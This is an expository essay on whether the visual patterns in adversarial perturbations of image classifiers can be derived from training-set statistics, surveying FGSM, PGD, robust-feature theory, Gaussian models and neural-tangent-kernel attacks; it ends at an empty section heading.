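# Can the Visual Patterns in Adversarial Perturbations Be Derived from the Training Dataset?

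## What an adversarial perturbation is and what deriving its pattern would mean

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberately chosen change to an input that makes a machine-learning model misclassify it. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the example that most introductions reproduce. It starts with a photograph that GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, correctly labelled a panda. Each pixel value was moved up or down by 0.007, the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record on GoogLeNet's scale. GoogLeNet then labelled the photograph a gibbon, although the two versions look the same to a person. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates such attacks on simple spam filters to 2004 and effective methods against neural networks to 2013.

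The difference between an altered photograph and the original, when magnified, usually looks like coloured static, but it has structure. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) describes how to compute one fixed pattern per class, which an attacker can add to any image to stop a network from predicting that class. A class-specific pattern is structure that perturbations share because they push the network's prediction towards, or away from, one class. The question is where such patterns originate, and in particular whether someone who has only the labelled training images could compute them without using the model.

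### Scores, gradients and budgets

A colour image from CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes such as frog, truck and airplane, is a list of 3,072 numbers, with three colour values for each of its 32 by 32 pixels. A classifier turns this list $x$ into a score $S_c(x)$ for each class $c$ and returns the class with the highest score (*SmoothGrad*, 2017). In a neural network, the scores also depend on many adjustable numbers called weights, written $\theta$. Training starts from random weights and changes them step by step to reduce a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, a number that grows as the score for the correct label $y$ falls behind the others. The seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the images.

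Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. An attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, called the input gradient, $\nabla_x L$. Each entry gives how fast the loss rises as one pixel value increases. The input gradient has the same shape as the image, so it can be displayed as a picture.

Some rule has to keep the change small, or the attacker could simply paste in a gibbon. That rule is the perturbation budget, $\varepsilon$, the largest size allowed for the perturbation $\delta$ under a stated measure of size, called a norm. Two norms dominate the literature:

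$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

An L-infinity budget caps the change to any single pixel value, and an L2 budget caps the overall length of the change. For CIFAR-10, with pixel values between 0 and 1, *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses an L-infinity budget of 4/255 and an L2 budget of 0.314. Changing all 3,072 values by 4/255 produces an L2 length of about 0.87, far over the L2 budget, while the L2 budget would let an attacker change one value by 0.314, twenty times the L-infinity cap. The choice of norm therefore affects how the perturbation looks, separately from any influence of the training data.

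### One step and many steps

The simplest attack can be derived from a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum $w^\top x$. Adding $\delta$ changes the score by $w^\top \delta$. Under an L-infinity budget of $\varepsilon$, the score rises most when every pixel value moves by the full $\varepsilon$, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. With $n$ pixel values and an average absolute weight of $m$, the score rises by $\varepsilon m n$. This increase grows with $n$ while the L-infinity size of the perturbation stays at $\varepsilon$, so in a large image many invisible changes can together change the classification.

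Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy carried this over to neural networks by treating the loss as linear near the image. The result is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The formula is exact for logistic regression, a linear classifier for two classes. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean digits and 99% on digits perturbed with $\varepsilon = 0.25$. The pattern is the sign of the weights, and it is the same for every image except that its signs are reversed between the two digits. Even so, the researchers found that a person could not readily connect it with the difference between a 3 and a 7.

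The stronger attack, and the usual one in current work, repeats the step. Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is a small step size and $\Pi$ pulls the image back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. Attackers often run it several times from random starting points. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, for example, used 50 steps and five restarts.

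When Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from many random points around the same image, the final losses clustered tightly, but the perturbations were about as far apart as random points in the budget and at angles close to 90 degrees to each other. One model and one image thus have many equally good perturbations with little in common pixel by pixel. A derivation needs a more stable target, such as the input gradient or whatever a large number of perturbations towards one class share.

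### Targeted, untargeted and universal perturbations

The formulas above are untargeted: they raise the loss on the correct label, and any wrong answer will do. A targeted attack picks a wrong class $t$ and lowers the loss on that label instead. In FGSM this flips a sign, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) sets out side by side:

$$\delta = -\varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, t)\big).$$

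Targeted attacks are the natural place to look for class-specific patterns, because the attacker has fixed the class.

Both kinds are computed separately for each image. A universal perturbation is a single perturbation that causes errors on most images it is added to. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a single $v$ within the budget that changes a network's answer on at least a chosen share of images. Their algorithm goes through a set of images. Whenever $v$ does not yet change the network's answer on an image, the algorithm adds to $v$ the smallest push that sends that image across the boundary to another class, then shrinks $v$ back to the budget. They computed $v$ from 10,000 training images and tested it on 50,000 others from ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes. With an L-infinity budget of 10 on what is effectively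 a 0–255 pixel scale, the method changed the answers of six networks on 78% to 94% of the images.

In that experiment, the perturbation for GoogLeNet sent most images to a few dominant labels, although the algorithm does not target any label. Even an untargeted pattern can therefore carry class structure. Five universal perturbations for GoogLeNet, built by shuffling the images differently, looked alike, but their normalised inner products were at most 0.1 (1 would mean identical up to scale, 0 unrelated pixel by pixel). A fine texture and a copy of it shifted by a few pixels would similarly look alike but have a low inner product. A theory that derives the pattern could therefore get the texture right and still fail a pixel-by-pixel comparison.

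### What magnification reveals

When magnified, perturbations for ordinarily trained networks mostly look like fine-grained noise. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues displayed input gradients for networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and part of ImageNet, and found no pattern that a person could make out. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, still list this noise-like look among the facts that any theory of adversarial examples has to explain, and report that no explanation is widely accepted. There are exceptions, such as the building-like shapes that *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) reports in universal perturbations against CLIP models, which learn from images paired with captions.

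Networks that have gone through adversarial training look different. Adversarial training fits the weights to perturbed images, with their correct labels, in place of clean ones or alongside them:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is an attack, usually PGD, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the images the attack produces. This adversarial training makes networks harder to fool but, according to NIST, lowers their accuracy on clean images. Tsipras and colleagues found that the input gradients of such networks follow edges and other features that people notice, and that large perturbations often make an image look to a person like another class. The budgets for those perturbations were much larger than the ones used in training, so the recognisable shapes are partly due to the larger budget.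 The input gradients don't depend on a budget chosen afterwards, and they differ just as clearly from those of ordinary networks.

That contrast limits what a dataset can determine. The ordinary and the adversarially trained network used the same images and labels, but their patterns are visibly different. A method that uses only the dataset gives one answer per dataset, so it can be right for at most one of the two networks.

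### Three strengths of the claim

Deriving the pattern is a narrower task than explaining why models are vulnerable. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023) reviews 77 papers on how training data affect robustness. The properties it covers, such as the number of samples, the number of dimensions and the distance between classes, affect how easily a model fails, but none of them determines the perturbation's value at each pixel. A derivation has to produce an image that can be compared with the perturbation from an attack on a real network.

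Write the trained weights as

$$\theta = T(D, A, R, s),$$

where $D$ is the dataset, $A$ the architecture (the network's layers and how they connect), $R$ the learning rule and $s$ the seed. With all four fixed, training is a repeatable calculation. Every input gradient is a function of the image, the label and these four ingredients, with nothing left over. In one sense, then, the data trivially yield the pattern: train a network on them and attack it. A claim worth testing has to restrict the recipe, and there are three natural places to draw the line.

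The strongest version is a dataset-only derivation, which computes the pattern from statistics of the labelled images without a model. If it succeeds, the architecture hardly matters, and two very different networks with the same training images should have the same class-specific patterns. A training-free derivation uses the dataset plus a stated architecture and learning rule, and replaces the training run with a formula. It can still work if the pattern differs between architectures, but if retraining from a new seed changes the pattern, it can at best capture the part that stays the same. In the weakest version, the pattern can be obtained only from the trained weights. The dataset still matters, but one has to train the network to find the pattern. The class-wise method of 2019 fits here, since it uses no validation images to compute its perturbations but does need a trained network.

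The weights of a two-class linear classifier depend on the learning rule as well as the data. If the classes have equally many images and the weights start at zero, one small step of gradient descent on the logistic loss makes the weights proportional to the average image of one class minus the average image of the other. If the same classifier is fit by least squares instead, the weights are proportional to that difference multiplied by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which records how strongly each pair of pixels varies together across the dataset. Multiplying by the inverse damps the directions in which images vary a lot and amplifies those in which they hardly vary, so the two sets of weights can look very different when displayed as images. Both can be computed directly from the data without iterative training, but you can't tell from the images and labels alone which rule was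 used.

### What counts as a statistic

The phrase "computed from dataset statistics" covers quantities of very different sizes. The simplest are class means, which for CIFAR-10 consist of 3,072 numbers per class. The covariance has about 4.7 million distinct numbers per class, and third-order statistics, which record how triples of pixels vary together, have about 4.8 billion. The 5,000 training images of one class contain only about 15 million pixel values, so from third order upwards the full table is larger than the images it describes and is no longer a summary of them.

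In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) made artificial images that matched the means and covariances of each class and were otherwise as random as possible. Networks trained on real images classified these artificial images well early in training, but lost the ability later as they became sensitive to higher-order structure. To a person, the artificial CIFAR-10 images look nothing like their classes. *Learning from higher-order statistics, efficiently* (2023) cites an experiment in which removing the higher-order structure from each class of the CIFAR-10 training set cut the test accuracy of various networks by up to 65 percentage points. A pattern built from means and covariances should therefore fit a network better early in training than at the end of training, though neither experiment measured perturbations.

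At the extreme, the "statistics" could be the whole training set. The claim that they predict the perturbation is then easy to satisfy, because a function of the whole training set can include a complete training run. But if only the entire dataset predicts the perturbation, we learn little beyond the fact that training depends on its data. If a class-mean difference predicted it, by contrast, we would learn which property of the images matters and could say what would happen if that property changed.

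### How much each ingredient contributes

All four ingredients always take part, so it is useful to ask how much the pattern changes when one changes and the rest stay fixed. The available comparisons show that the dataset does not act alone. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) used synthetic data in which the informative coordinates differ from one example to the next. A linear model had the same gradient for every example. An ordinary network with one hidden layer had gradients that varied, but they also had large values on coordinates that mattered only for other examples. Adversarial training largely removed this leakage. On photographs, *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) shows FGSM producing visibly different patterns on two architectures, DeiT-Small and Wide-ResNet. That comparison covers only three images and does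 not separate the effect of the architecture from that of the seed.

The contributions of the data and the architecture can also be hard to separate. In *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, Batterman and Woodward (2025) argue that the structure of images explains why networks generalise to new ones. A referee objected that if an architecture favours smooth functions, and smooth functions suit images, one could credit the success to the architecture alone. Batterman and Woodward reply that a preference for smooth functions does not explain its own success, which depends on brightness in real images mostly changing gradually from pixel to pixel. The same dispute can arise over a perturbation that needs both a particular kind of image and a particular kind of network.

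The random seed is the easiest ingredient to isolate. A researcher can train two networks with the same architecture, data and learning rule but different seeds, then attack both on the same images. Any differences between the perturbations that aren't due to PGD's random starting points are specific to the model, and can't be derived from the dataset, architecture and learning rule. The starting points have to be accounted for because they can make two perturbations nearly perpendicular even when the network is the same.

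## The view that the pattern is a feature of the data

A dataset-only derivation can succeed only if the labelled images contain the pattern in some form before any training. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that they do, because image datasets contain signals that predict the class well but that a tiny change to the image can reverse. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network learns to rely on these signals as readily as on an animal's ears or tail. An attack reverses these signals, which takes far less change than removing an ear. The perturbation looks like noise because people don't use these signals, but they are real properties of the photographs.

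To support this view, Ilyas and colleagues trained new networks on perturbed images labeled with the classes the attack had targeted, and those networks classified ordinary photographs far better than chance. This result bears on whether perturbations contain information about the class. Whether anyone can compute the perturbation from the data is a separate question that depends on what exactly a feature is.

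### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Take two classes, with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, shifted and scaled so that across the dataset it has mean zero and variance one. A feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if it correlates with the label at least that strongly on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y \cdot f(x)\big] \ge \rho.$$

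It is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma > 0$, if a correlation of at least $\gamma$ survives when an attacker picks the worst allowed perturbation for every image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma.$$

The set $\Delta(x)$ contains the perturbations within the budget. A useful non-robust feature has a $\rho$ clearly above zero but is not $\gamma$-robustly useful for any $\gamma \ge 0$, so the attacker can make its average correlation with the label negative. Neither definition involves people or fine detail. Whether a feature counts as robust depends on the norm and the budget, so a feature that is robust at a budget of 1/255 may not be robust at 8/255.

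In this framework, a classifier returns the sign of a weighted sum of its features. For a deep network, the features are the activations of the last layer before the scores. Giving more weight to a useful feature lowers an ordinary loss, whether or not the feature is robust. In adversarial training, a feature that the attacker can reverse raises the loss, so the network learns to rely on it less.

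Because the definition counts any function of the image as a feature, *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) considers only features that correlate statistically with the data distribution. It also points out that the 2019 theory leaves out perturbations that fool a network without using such features. Ilyas and colleagues claim that useful non-robust features cause vulnerability, but they acknowledge in a footnote that it may have other causes too.

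### Two Gaussian classes

The definitions tell us what kind of thing the pattern would be but don't produce an image. For that, Ilyas and colleagues turn to a case simple enough to solve. The two classes are Gaussian, meaning that their mean and covariance fix everything about them. The means are $\mu$ and $-\mu$, and the covariance $\Sigma$ is the same for both:

$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu,\ \Sigma).$$

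The learner estimates $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the training images most probable. With enough data, it recovers the true values.

The learned covariance brings its own measure of distance. The Mahalanobis distance between an image and its class mean, $\sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}$, counts a step in units of how much images normally vary in that direction. A step of 0.1 is large where images vary by 0.05 and negligible where they vary by 1. The attacker's L2 norm counts both steps as 0.1. Ilyas and colleagues trace vulnerability to this mismatch. They consider an attacker who raises the learner's loss but pays a penalty of strength $C$ for the size of the perturbation. Up to a constant factor, the loss in $d$ dimensions rises by

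$$\mathrm{tr}\Big[\big(I + (C\,\Sigma - I)^{-1}\big)^2\Big] - d.$$

For a fixed total variance, this rise is smallest when the variance is equal in all directions, because the two measures of distance then agree up to scale. With $C = 500$ and two directions whose variances are 1 and 0.0025, the formula gives a rise of about 24, compared with about 0.016 if the same total variance were split equally.

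The theorem alone does not yield a class-specific pattern. Its attacker raises the Gaussian loss, which measures how improbable an image is under its own class, and the best perturbation is $(\lambda\Sigma - I)^{-1}(x - \mu)$, where the budget sets $\lambda$. This pushes each image further from its class mean in the directions where it already deviates, mostly those with low variance. The perturbations do not depend on the other class, and they average to zero over the images of a class.

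An attacker who wants to change the label needs a different calculation. The best classifier compares the probability of the image under the two classes:

$$\log \frac{p(x \mid y=+1)}{p(x \mid y=-1)} = \tfrac12 (x+\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x+\mu) - \tfrac12 (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu) = 2\,\mu^\top \Sigma^{-1} x.$$

The quadratic terms cancel because the covariances are equal. What remains is a linear classifier with weights $w = \Sigma^{-1}\mu$, and no other classifier, linear or not, is more accurate on these two classes. To reach the boundary, the attacker needs a $\delta$ with $w^\top(x+\delta) = 0$. A perturbation of given length changes $w^\top x$ most when it is parallel to $w$, so the shortest one is

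$$\delta = -\,\frac{w^\top x}{\|w\|_2^2}\; w, \qquad w = \Sigma^{-1}\mu.$$

As with any linear classifier, every image gets the same pattern, up to length and sign. The class-mean difference points along $\mu$, and the attack points the same way only if multiplying $\mu$ by $\Sigma$ leaves its direction unchanged, as when all directions have equal variance. For Gaussian classes, anyone with the labelled images can therefore derive the perturbation from the dataset alone, by estimating two means and a covariance and inverting one matrix.

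### A coarse component and a fine one

Suppose an image has only two components, a coarse one such as overall brightness and a fine one such as a faint alternation between neighbouring pixels. Let $\mu = (1,\ 0.1)$ and $\Sigma = \mathrm{diag}(1,\ 0.0025)$. The classes differ ten times as much in the coarse component, but within a class its standard deviation is 1, while that of the fine component is only 0.05. The class mean therefore lies one standard deviation from zero in the coarse component and two in the fine one. Classifying by the coarse component alone gives 84% accuracy, by the fine one alone 97.7%, and by both together 98.7%.

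The weights are $\Sigma^{-1}\mu = (1,\ 40)$. From a class mean, the boundary is 0.125 away along the weight vector and 1.005 away along the class-mean difference. The shorter perturbation changes the coarse component by 0.003 and the fine one by 0.125, from 0.1 to −0.025. A viewer would see a faint, fine-grained overlay on an image whose brightness has hardly changed. Yet the classifier is the best possible one for these data and has not overfitted.

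Ilyas and colleagues also solved the robust version of the problem, with a small simplification that becomes exact in high dimensions. Adversarial training under an L2 budget learns the true mean but replaces the covariance by

$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac12 \Sigma + \tfrac1\lambda I + \sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda \Sigma + \tfrac14 \Sigma^2},$$

where $1/\lambda$ grows with the budget. The added multiple of the identity matrix raises the small variances most, so the fine component loses its advantage. With $1/\lambda = 0.1$, which corresponds to a typical perturbation length of about 0.31, the example changes as follows. The nearest-mean classifier, which assigns an image to the class with the closer average, is there for comparison.

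| Classifier | Weights (coarse, fine) | Accuracy | Distance from class mean to boundary | Angle to class-mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest mean | (1, 0.1) | 84.4% | 1.005 | 0° |
| Adversarially trained | (1, 1.02) | 86.4% | 0.77 | 40° |
| Most accurate | (1, 40) | 98.7% | 0.125 | 83° |

The smaller angle in the middle row matches what Tsipras and colleagues saw in real networks, whose input gradients became recognisable after adversarial training. But Ilyas and colleagues prove the improvement only for the worst-case direction of $\mu$, and in more than two dimensions it need not hold for every pair of classes.

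*The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) gives the corresponding robust weights for L-infinity budgets as $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu - \varepsilon z^*)$, where $z^*$ is the shift, with no entry larger than 1 in magnitude, that makes the two classes hardest to tell apart. No nonlinear classifier does better against an attacker with this budget. If the two components of the example were pixels and the budget were 0.1, the attacker could erase the fine difference, and the robust weights would be proportional to (1, 0). The same dataset therefore has both an ordinary pattern and a robust one, and both follow from the mean and covariance once we know which kind of training was used.

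### Why natural images might produce noise

The example works because the fine component varies so little, and real photographs have that property. Any image is a sum of waves, from slow changes in brightness across the whole frame to rapid changes between adjacent pixels. The power spectrum gives the images' variance at each spatial frequency $k$, the number of cycles per image. Batterman and Woodward describe a study by Ruderman and Bialek in which the variance fell as $1/k^{1.81}$ in photographs from a New Jersey park, mostly of trees, rocks and a stream. *Multiscale Relevance of Natural Images* (2023) reports an exponent of 2.0 ± 0.1 at low frequencies in patches of a natural scene. According to *Dead leaves and the dirty ground* (2012), even very different natural images have nearly the same spectrum, and mammograms also follow a power law, usually a steeper one. Batterman and Woodward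 also describe work by Levi and Oz on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, in which the bulk of the covariance's eigenvalues, the variances along its independent directions, also falls off as a power law.

If image statistics are the same in every part of the frame, the waves don't correlate with each other, and multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ just divides each wave by its variance. The weight on a wave is then

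$$w(k) = \frac{\mu(k)}{S(k)} \propto k^2 \mu(k),$$

where $\mu(k)$ is the size of the class-mean difference at that frequency and $S(k) \propto 1/k^2$ is the variance. Along a row of a CIFAR-10 image, $k$ runs from 1 to 16, so the variance at the finest scale is 256 times smaller than at the coarsest. If the class-mean difference shrinks 16-fold over that range, the finest waves get 16 times the weight of the coarsest and the pattern looks like noise. If it shrinks 256-fold, all waves get equal weight, and if it shrinks faster still, the coarse waves get more weight. The condition for a noise-like pattern is that class differences fall more slowly than the variance as detail becomes finer. Because an image has many more fine waves than coarse ones, fine detail can dominate the pattern as a whole even when the condition narrowly fails for individual waves.

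The linear account needs fine differences between class means, which arise only from detail that stays in the same position from photograph to photograph. Photographs may not have enough of it. Centred objects and bright skies create consistent differences at coarse scales, but the texture of fur falls on different pixels each time and mostly cancels in the average. If the statistics within each class were identical everywhere in the frame, the average frog and the average truck would both be plain patches of colour, and their difference would have no fine detail for $\Sigma^{-1}$ to amplify.

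### Goh's linear features

Gabriel Goh looked for useful non-robust features in CIFAR-10 directly. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, considers only linear features $f(x) = a^\top x / \|a\|_\Sigma$, where $\|a\|_\Sigma = \sqrt{a^\top \Sigma a}$ is the standard deviation of $a^\top x$ and $\Sigma$ is now the covariance over both classes together. For such a feature the robust usefulness splits into two terms:

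$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y f(x+\delta)\Big] = \mathbb{E}\big[y f(x)\big] - \varepsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_*}{\|a\|_\Sigma}.$$

Here $\|a\|_*$ is the dual norm, which is the L2 length for an L2 attacker and the sum of absolute values for an L-infinity attacker. Under an L2 attack, a feature therefore loses more usefulness the less the images vary along it. In the two-component example, a budget of 0.125 lowers the usefulness of the coarse feature from 0.71 to 0.62 and that of the fine feature from 0.89 to −0.22, so the fine feature meets the definition of a useful non-robust feature.

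Goh then plotted real features for separating trucks from frogs, using the singular vectors of the data, which are the directions along which the images vary independently. The high-frequency ones were less robust and less useful, and none stood out as useful and non-robust. This seems to count against the feature view, but it does not settle whether the condition holds. The best linear classifier weights each singular vector by its usefulness divided by its standard deviation, so the weights can still be larger for finer detail if the standard deviation falls faster than the usefulness.

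Goh built useful non-robust features from these parts in two ways. One was an ensemble, in which he took every feature below a threshold of robustness, gave each the sign that agrees with the label, and added them up. Independent weak signals accumulate in such a sum. For example, a hundred uncorrelated, roughly normal features of equal variance, each with a usefulness of 0.05, classify about 52% of images correctly one at a time, while their sum has a usefulness of 0.5 and classifies about 72% correctly. The ensemble remains fragile because an attacker can change all the features slightly at once. Goh considered it the closest to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind. It also resembles the noise-like overlay, in which many faint changes together carry the signal.

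The other construction mixes a robust, useful feature with a non-robust, useless one. Suppose the useful feature has a usefulness of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 1, and the useless one has a standard deviation of 0.01. A mixture with 5% of its weight on the useful feature still has a usefulness of 0.69, because the useless part barely varies. But a perturbation with an L2 budget of 0.05 can make that usefulness negative by changing the useless part. The mixture therefore counts as useful and non-robust by the 2019 definition, although the data contain no fragile signal. Goh called this a flaw in the definition, and Ilyas and colleagues agreed that their framework allows it. They replied that their relabelled training sets rule it out as the main explanation, since perturbing only the useless part would have taught the new networks to associate the useful feature with the wrong class.

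The two constructions lead to opposite expectations about whether the pattern can be derived from the data. The best linear classifier gives weight to the members of an ensemble, so $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$ contains them. It gives zero weight to a useless direction, meaning one along which the class means agree and which is uncorrelated with the others. If real networks mix such directions into their features, the resulting perturbations contain a part that cannot be derived from the class means and covariance.

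### Digits, and the danger of dividing by small variances

Handwritten digits provide a test of the condition. In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) said that the weights separating 3s from 7s looked roughly like the average 3 minus the average 7, disagreeing with Goodfellow and colleagues, who found them hard to interpret. They fitted a linear support vector machine, a classifier that maximises the gap between the classes, at seven strengths of regularisation, the penalty that keeps weights small. With the heaviest penalty, the weights were about 4 degrees from the class-mean difference. With the lightest, they were 83 degrees away and looked like random noise. The test error was lowest in between, where the weights still changed slowly across the image. The noise appeared only as the training error approached zero and the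 test error rose.

On this task, fine detail didn't help to classify new digits, so the condition fails, and the noise came from fitting chance patterns in the training sample. Tanay and Griffin suggested that overfitting might also explain the perturbations of deep networks. Ilyas and colleagues answered that perturbations from deep networks carry information that holds for new images, which chance patterns in one sample could not. Both may be right about their own cases, because digits are strokes on an empty background and have much less texture than photographs.

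The same experiments show a practical problem with computing $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. Tanay and Griffin rescaled the digits so that every independent direction had the same variance, and the classifier's test error was 1.5%. But rounding errors had left a trace of variance in directions that should have had none, and the classifier gave those directions very large weights. Input changes of around $10^{-18}$ were then enough to alter its answer. A usable derivation has to set a minimum variance, and the choice of minimum affects how much fine detail appears in the pattern.

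### Real classes are not Gaussian and real networks are not linear

The equal covariances are the easiest assumption to relax. If the classes have means $\mu_1, \mu_2$ and covariances $\Sigma_1, \Sigma_2$, the gradient of the log probability ratio is

$$\nabla_x \log\frac{p_1(x)}{p_2(x)} = \Sigma_2^{-1}(x-\mu_2) - \Sigma_1^{-1}(x-\mu_1).$$

This still comes from dataset statistics alone, but it depends on the image. Texture can also matter, even when two classes have identical averages. The gradient is then $(\Sigma_2^{-1} - \Sigma_1^{-1})$ times the image's deviation from that average, so the attack strengthens or weakens texture already in the photograph. A dataset-only derivation of this kind would give a formula to apply to each image rather than a single pattern per class.

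Covariances are not enough to distinguish natural classes. Batterman and Woodward argue that means and pairwise correlations can pick out an object in a photograph but cannot determine whether it is a dog or a cat. Richardson and Weiss (2020), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, found a similar limit for linear classifiers on real CIFAR-10 class pairs. The accuracy of a linear support vector machine was on average 25% below that of a nonlinear one, which was 7% below that of a convolutional network. So $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$ does not describe whatever the convolutional network used to gain that lead.

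There are two defences of the linear model. First, Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to the largely linear behaviour of networks, and if a network is close to linear around each image, its input gradient there acts as $w$. But this local $w$ varies from image to image, and Ilyas and colleagues themselves point to adversarial examples that violate local linearity. Second, a deep network is exactly linear in the features of its last layer, so the Gaussian analysis might apply there. This may well describe a trained network accurately, but it gives up the claim that the patterns can be derived from the dataset alone, because nobody can calculate those features' means and covariances without first training the network.

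*Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. On 5,002 images, only the ordinary network was right, and removing fine detail cut its accuracy from 100% to 23.7%. This fits the view that ordinary networks depend on fine, useful signals. On another 2,140 images, only the adversarially trained network was right. Removing fine detail from these raised the ordinary network's accuracy from 0% to 31.8%, so the detail had been misleading it. The researchers then transplanted the misleading detail onto other images. A linear score is the sum of coarse and fine contributions, so misleading detail should push it in the same direction on any image. The wrong label carried over in only 0.17% of pairs. Some failures were to be expected because both networks had classified every host image correctly,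 but a rate this low is hard to reconcile with one fixed pattern per class.

*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports that medical images also contain such features and describes them as noise-like when isolated. But neither result establishes that the images' statistics determine which fine signals a network learns.

Richardson and Weiss examined this with datasets for which they could calculate the best classifier. They fitted a mixture of many Gaussians to each class of face photographs or digits and drew new images from the mixtures, so they knew the exact probability of every image under each class. They proved that the best classifier is robust when the small variances match across the classes. When one class hardly varies in a direction in which the other varies freely, the best classifier is fragile, because a tiny step in that direction makes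 an image from the first class extremely unlikely under that class. This extends the mismatch that Ilyas and colleagues described beyond linear classifiers.

They then trained convolutional networks on the 15 datasets with matching variances, and all 15 were vulnerable. For smiling versus unsmiling faces, the average L2 change needed to alter the answer was 3.14 for the best classifier, 2.23 for a nonlinear support vector machine, and 0.86 for the network. Changes of around 3 were easy to see in these images, while changes below 1.5 were nearly invisible. Using wider or deeper networks, or training on up to a million images, did not improve robustness, so chance features of a small sample are an unlikely cause.

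The strongest evidence against deriving the patterns from the dataset alone comes from their simplest dataset, where every assumption of the Gaussian model holds. Each class consisted of one face with independent noise of equal strength on every pixel. Since all directions have the same variance, $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$ is the difference between the two faces, and the best classifier switches its answer only after a large, visible change towards the other face. A convolutional network trained on these images switched its answer after small changes. No other direction in the data carries information about the class, so we have to look for the cause of the network's fragility in its architecture and training.

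## The view that the pattern follows from the data together with the architecture and training rule

A pattern that comes partly from the architecture and training rule may still be derivable without training a network, because both are known before training starts. The derivation needs a formula for the outcome of training. Such formulas exist for very wide networks and, under narrower conditions, for two-layer networks of any width.

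### The neural tangent kernel

Take a network with a single output $f(x)$, positive for one class and negative for the other, and let gradient descent make one small step that raises the output on a training image $x'$. The step moves the weights along $\nabla_\theta f(x')$, the direction in which $f(x')$ rises fastest. It also changes the output on every other image $x$, by an amount proportional to

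$$K(x, x') = \nabla_\theta f(x)^\top \nabla_\theta f(x').$$

This quantity is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). It is large when the network's outputs for two images depend on the same weights in the same way, so that training on one image also changes the output for the other. The architecture affects the kernel because it determines which weights act on which pixels.

In an ordinary network $K$ changes as the weights change. If the layers are infinitely wide, the random start has the right scale and the learning rate is small, each weight moves so little that $K$ keeps its initial value, and that value depends on the architecture but not on the random numbers drawn. Training then has an exact solution. With squared error as the loss, $n$ training images $x_i$ and labels $y_i = \pm 1$, the average output after training for a time $t$ is

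$$f_t(x) = \sum_{i=1}^n a_i(t)\, K(x, x_i), \qquad a(t) = \mathbf{K}^{-1}\big(I - e^{-\eta \mathbf{K} t}\big)\, y,$$

where $\mathbf{K}$ is the table of kernel values for all pairs of training images and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The output on a new image is thus a weighted vote of the training images, and each vote counts in proportion to the kernel's measure of similarity.

Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, differentiated this expression with respect to the pixels:

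$$\nabla_x f_t(x) = \sum_{i=1}^n a_i(t)\, \nabla_x K(x, x_i), \qquad \delta = -\varepsilon\, y \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x f_t(x)\big).$$

The right-hand sides contain training images, labels, a kernel determined by the architecture, a learning rate and a training time, but no trained weights. An attacker who knows the dataset and the architecture could compute $\delta$ before anyone trains the network, so Tsilivis and Kempe call the attack "training-free".

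### The formula on two images

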